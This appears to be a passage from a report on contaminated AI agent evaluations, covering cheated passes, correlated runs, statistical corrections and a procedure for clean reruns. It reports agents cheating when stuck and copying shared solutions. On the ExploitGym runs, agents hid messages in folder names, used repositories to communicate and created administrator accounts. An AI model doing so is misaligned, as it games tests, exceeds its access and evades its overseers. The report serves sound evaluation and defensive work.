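Evaluators also pass information from one run to the next, usually to improve the test. After reading transcripts from earlier runs, CAISI rewrote the rules for CVE-Bench, in which agents exploit known software flaws. The old prompt allowed agents to use only the information and files provided. The new one lets them download the target's source code, but requires them to exploit the specified flaw. Access to the source code could raise a model's score and the stricter requirement could lower it, so scores from before and after the rewrite aren't comparable.

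CAISI also found that its clearer prompts led to fewer false alarms from the AI reviewers that checked the transcripts. If fewer runs are flagged after such a change, the cause could be better behaviour, a more accurate review or both.

### One solution copied by later runs

Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a task, and an evaluator runs it ten times in sequence. If the runs are independent, the expected number of successes is one. Now suppose the first successful run leaves its solution in a shared folder, and every later run finds and submits it.

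Run number i then passes unless all of the first i runs would have failed on their own, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9^i. That is 10 percent for the first run, 19 percent for the second and 65 percent for the tenth. Adding up the ten chances gives

expected passes = 10 − 9 · (1 − 0.9^10) ≈ 4.1.

The measured success rate therefore averages 41 percent, about four times the true rate. Adding runs increases the error because a larger share of the runs then comes after the first success. With 100 runs, the measured rate would average 91 percent.

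The number of passes also varies far more than the evaluator would expect. In 35 percent of such batches no run passes, and in 10 percent all ten do. The variance is about six times that for ten independent runs, each with a 41 percent chance of passing.

Copying from the shared folder doesn't change the 65 percent chance that at least one of the ten runs passes, since the first success has to be genuine. But an evaluator who put the measured 41 percent pass rate into the usual formula for pass@10 would get 99.5 percent.

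### How much information correlated runs carry

Runs can also influence one another without changing the average success rate. A note might help some runs and mislead others, for instance, so that runs which share it tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results of two runs in the same group. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. For groups of m runs, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

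design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 100 runs in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 runs are as informative as about 27 independent ones. If half of the 100 pass, the 95 percent margin of error is about 19 percentage points in each direction, while an evaluator who assumed independence would report about 10.

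Adding runs to the same ten groups barely helps. With 100 runs in each group, the evaluator would have 1,000 runs but only about as much information as 33 independent runs would provide. Dividing the original 100 runs among more groups is much better, and isolating every run is best.

Even a tiny correlation between runs matters when the group is large. METR found about 1,200 agents on the ExploitGym board. If the results of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.01, the whole group would provide only about as much information as 92 independent runs. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and some agents influenced one another much more than others did.

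Correlation between runs also lowers pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, because successes cluster in a few groups of runs and leave more groups with none. If each of ten runs has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65 percent when the runs are independent. It falls to about 36 percent with a correlation of 0.3, under a standard model of clustered successes (the beta-binomial), and to 10 percent with a correlation of 1. Evaluators can avoid this error in pass@k by counting successes in isolated runs.

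The design effect corrects the margin of error but not the average. In the shared folder example, it would widen the interval around 41 percent even though the true rate is 10 percent.

Runs of the same task tend to agree even without contamination, because some tasks are easier than others. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites such as online shops. The model solved 68.0 percent of the tasks in an average run, 71.7 percent at least once in two runs and 74.0 percent at least once in five. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.83 between two runs of the same task.

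Differences in difficulty probably explain most of that correlation. But a website that kept the orders or posts from one run could add to it, and pass rates alone can't separate the two causes. An evaluator could separate them by giving some runs of each task their own fresh copy of the website and having the others share one. Any extra agreement among the runs that shared a copy would point to carry-over.

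### Replacing only the suspect runs

When an evaluator finds a cheated pass, rerunning that task can introduce a bias even if the new run is clean.

Suppose a model solves a task honestly half the time and cheats successfully whenever it fails. Every run passes, and half of the passes are cheated. The evaluator replaces each cheated pass with one new run, which counts as a failure if the model cheats again. Half of the new runs are honest passes, so the score is 50 + 25 = 75 percent, although the model solves the task only half the time. The score is too high because the model got a second attempt only in the runs where it first failed to solve the task.

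With two replacements the score would be 87.5 percent, and an evaluator who kept replacing runs until every one was honest would report 100 percent. In this example, one replacement turns the success rate into pass@2, the chance of at least one honest success in two attempts. Pass@2 is useful for a service that checks its output and retries once, but it doesn't measure how often a single run succeeds.

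The result is different for a model that cheats out of habit. Suppose another model also has a 50 percent chance of solving the task honestly, but in a random half of its runs it takes a shortcut without trying. These are the scores that each rule would give the two models:

| Rule for cheated passes | Cheats only when stuck | Cheats at random |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 100% | 50% |
| Mark as failures | 50% | 25% |
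| Replace once, shortcut still available | 75% | 37.5% |
| Replace once, shortcut removed | 75% | 50% |
| Rerun everything, shortcut removed | 50% | 50% |

As with METR's time horizons, counting cheated passes as failures makes sense if the model cheats only when stuck, and discarding them makes sense if it cheats at random. Replacing them with new runs is valid only if the model cheats at random and the evaluator has removed the shortcut.

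Only a full rerun without the shortcut measures both models' ability correctly. The evaluator then doesn't need to know why they cheated.

CAISI suggests that evaluators may discard cheated runs when they are rare, and build a check into the scorer that marks them as failures when they are common. Discarding rare cheated runs is sensible because it gives nearly the same score as marking them as failures. If a model passes half its runs and 0.3 percent of all runs are cheated passes, its pass rate is 49.8 percent if those runs are discarded and 49.7 percent if they are marked as failures.

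When models cheat more, it matters whether evaluators discard cheated passes or mark them as failures. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, discarding them would raise the score from 26.1 to 30.8 percent, which is still below what the models scored without cheating when the prompt banned it.

Selectively replacing runs is acceptable when few are replaced, because it can't raise the score by more than the share replaced. The 11 BrowseComp questions that Anthropic reran were 0.9 percent of the test, so the possible bias was smaller than the sampling error.

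### Published guidance on isolation

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks after studying 17 widely used ones and earlier reports of their faults. Three of its items concern the environment. Designers should clear all leftover data before each new task, keep agents away from the correct answers, and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues applied the full checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with the task setup in seven.

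The advice to freeze the environment is hard to follow in a test of live web search. A frozen collection of pages makes runs repeatable, but the test no longer measures whether an agent can cope with the live web.

CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. It now runs its coding tests fully offline and recommends that benchmark designers specify what access an agent should have. Otherwise, two evaluators can rerun the same benchmark under different conditions without knowing it.

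AISI is adding checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. Casheekar and Tangirala's paired replays support isolating runs, because separate storage removed the carry-over completely. But the replays used fixed commands, and an agent can search for another way to communicate.

### A procedure for rerunning a test

The cases and the arithmetic suggest the following order of work.

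1. Preserve the evidence before cleaning anything. Evaluators need the transcripts, disks and logs of shared services to work out which runs affected which. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account, and this helped it connect its own agents to the attack. The logs should record the time of every action and sit where agents can't change them. METR had to reconstruct the times of messages on the ExploitGym board, which introduced small errors.

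2. Look for leftovers everywhere the agents could write. A search for suspicious files isn't enough. OpenAI's agents had left messages in text files in May, but in July they put them in the names of folders, where a search of file contents would have missed them. On July 20, two weeks after the first clean-up, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

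3. Repair broken tasks, then freeze the new version. A scripted reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty answers passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. A broken task can also make a model suspect that it is in a test, as Anthropic saw when Opus 4.6 found a task's database empty. Evaluators should check the tasks that a model passed as well as those it failed, since repairing only the failures can raise the score unfairly.

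4. Rebuild each machine from a clean image. Deleting known leftovers doesn't remove the ones that nobody found. The image needs checking too, because SWE-bench's original images already contained the later fixes.

5. Give each run its own credentials and storage. OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for the package store. OpenAI removed it from new runs before it resumed testing, but this did not stop agents from posting notes in the same store. Separate credentials help investigators trace who wrote what, but they don't isolate runs that share storage. If runs must share a service, agents should be able to read from it but not write to it, including indirectly through requests that the service saves.

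6. Randomise the order of the runs. Suppose two models each have a 10 percent chance of solving the task in the shared-folder example. If an evaluator runs the first model ten times and then the second ten times, their measured rates average 41 and 80 percent. The second model appears twice as good only because it went last. In random order, both would average about 60 percent. That is still far too high, but the comparison is no longer biased.

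7. Plant a unique, harmless marker in each run. The evaluator puts a random string in every place where the agent can save data, then searches the other runs for it. If run 12 contains the marker from run 7, something has carried over. Scripts can test this cheaply before any model is involved. One script writes markers wherever an agent could, and after the reset another tries to find them. A missing marker proves little about places that the evaluator didn't think to mark, and a conspicuous one might alert a model that it is in a test.

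8. Test for a trend with run order. In the shared-folder example, the first five runs pass 26 percent of the time and the last five pass 56 percent. An evaluator can shuffle the order of results within each task many times, and count how often chance alone produces such a large gap. If four of ten runs pass, and they are the last four, chance would produce that order only once in 210 shuffles.

9. Report every run. The report should give the number of runs that the evaluator launched, stopped, excluded and repeated, with the reasons, and include the original scores next to the corrected ones. Evaluators should choose the rules for excluding and repeating runs before they see the new results. Otherwise they may keep rerunning disappointing results and stop when they like the score. Publishing transcripts also lets others check the work, as happened with SWE-bench, where outsiders could use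 public logs to assess the effect of the history leak.

A trend test can miss carry-over, because a public leak that exists before the first run affects all runs alike, and agents working at the same time can influence one another in either direction. A trend can also have another cause, such as a slower server or a changed website. Comparing isolated runs with runs that share an environment is more conclusive but needs a second set of runs.

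### Costs, and what cannot be cleaned

A full rerun of BrowseComp would have taken 1,266 questions instead of 11. Anthropic could have avoided the bias of selective replacement by rerunning a random sample of 200 questions, but the margin of error would have been about five percentage points, much larger than that bias. A full rerun is easier to justify when cheating affects a large share of the passes, or when many runs shared notes and nobody can tell which of them benefited.

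Isolation also removes things agents legitimately need. An evaluator can supply software packages in advance, but can't predict every page of documentation an agent might need. If the rerun has stricter network rules than the original test, the score may fall because the agent has lost useful tools as well as shortcuts. Running a reference solution that doesn't use shortcuts under the new rules would show whether the task is still solvable, though not how much harder it has become.

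Cleaning up after the ExploitGym runs took much more work than a reset. OpenAI began fully rebuilding the compromised computer cluster, its database and its storage. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of internal models, but on July 29 it found another version still in use.

A rebuild cannot remove public traces. Replacing the questions is more reliable than blocking known pages because the old traces then contain no answers to the new test, though agents may still learn from them how to cooperate or find a shortcut.

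Wiping a machine doesn't change what a model learned in training. OpenAI stopped training and using the internal model and all models derived from it, and moved the stored versions to restricted storage. This prevents the model from spreading the behaviour, but doesn't produce a clean version. A developer who wanted one would have to return to a version from before the contaminated training or train again without the contaminated material. If an earlier version exists, testing both versions in the same clean environment can show how their behaviour differs, although some of the difference may arise because the later version is more capable.

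Once evaluators have read transcripts from earlier runs, the prompts and rules they write will reflect what they read. They can limit this by keeping some tasks unseen until the rules are final. They still need to rerun an older model under the new rules before comparing its scores with new ones, and this may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.
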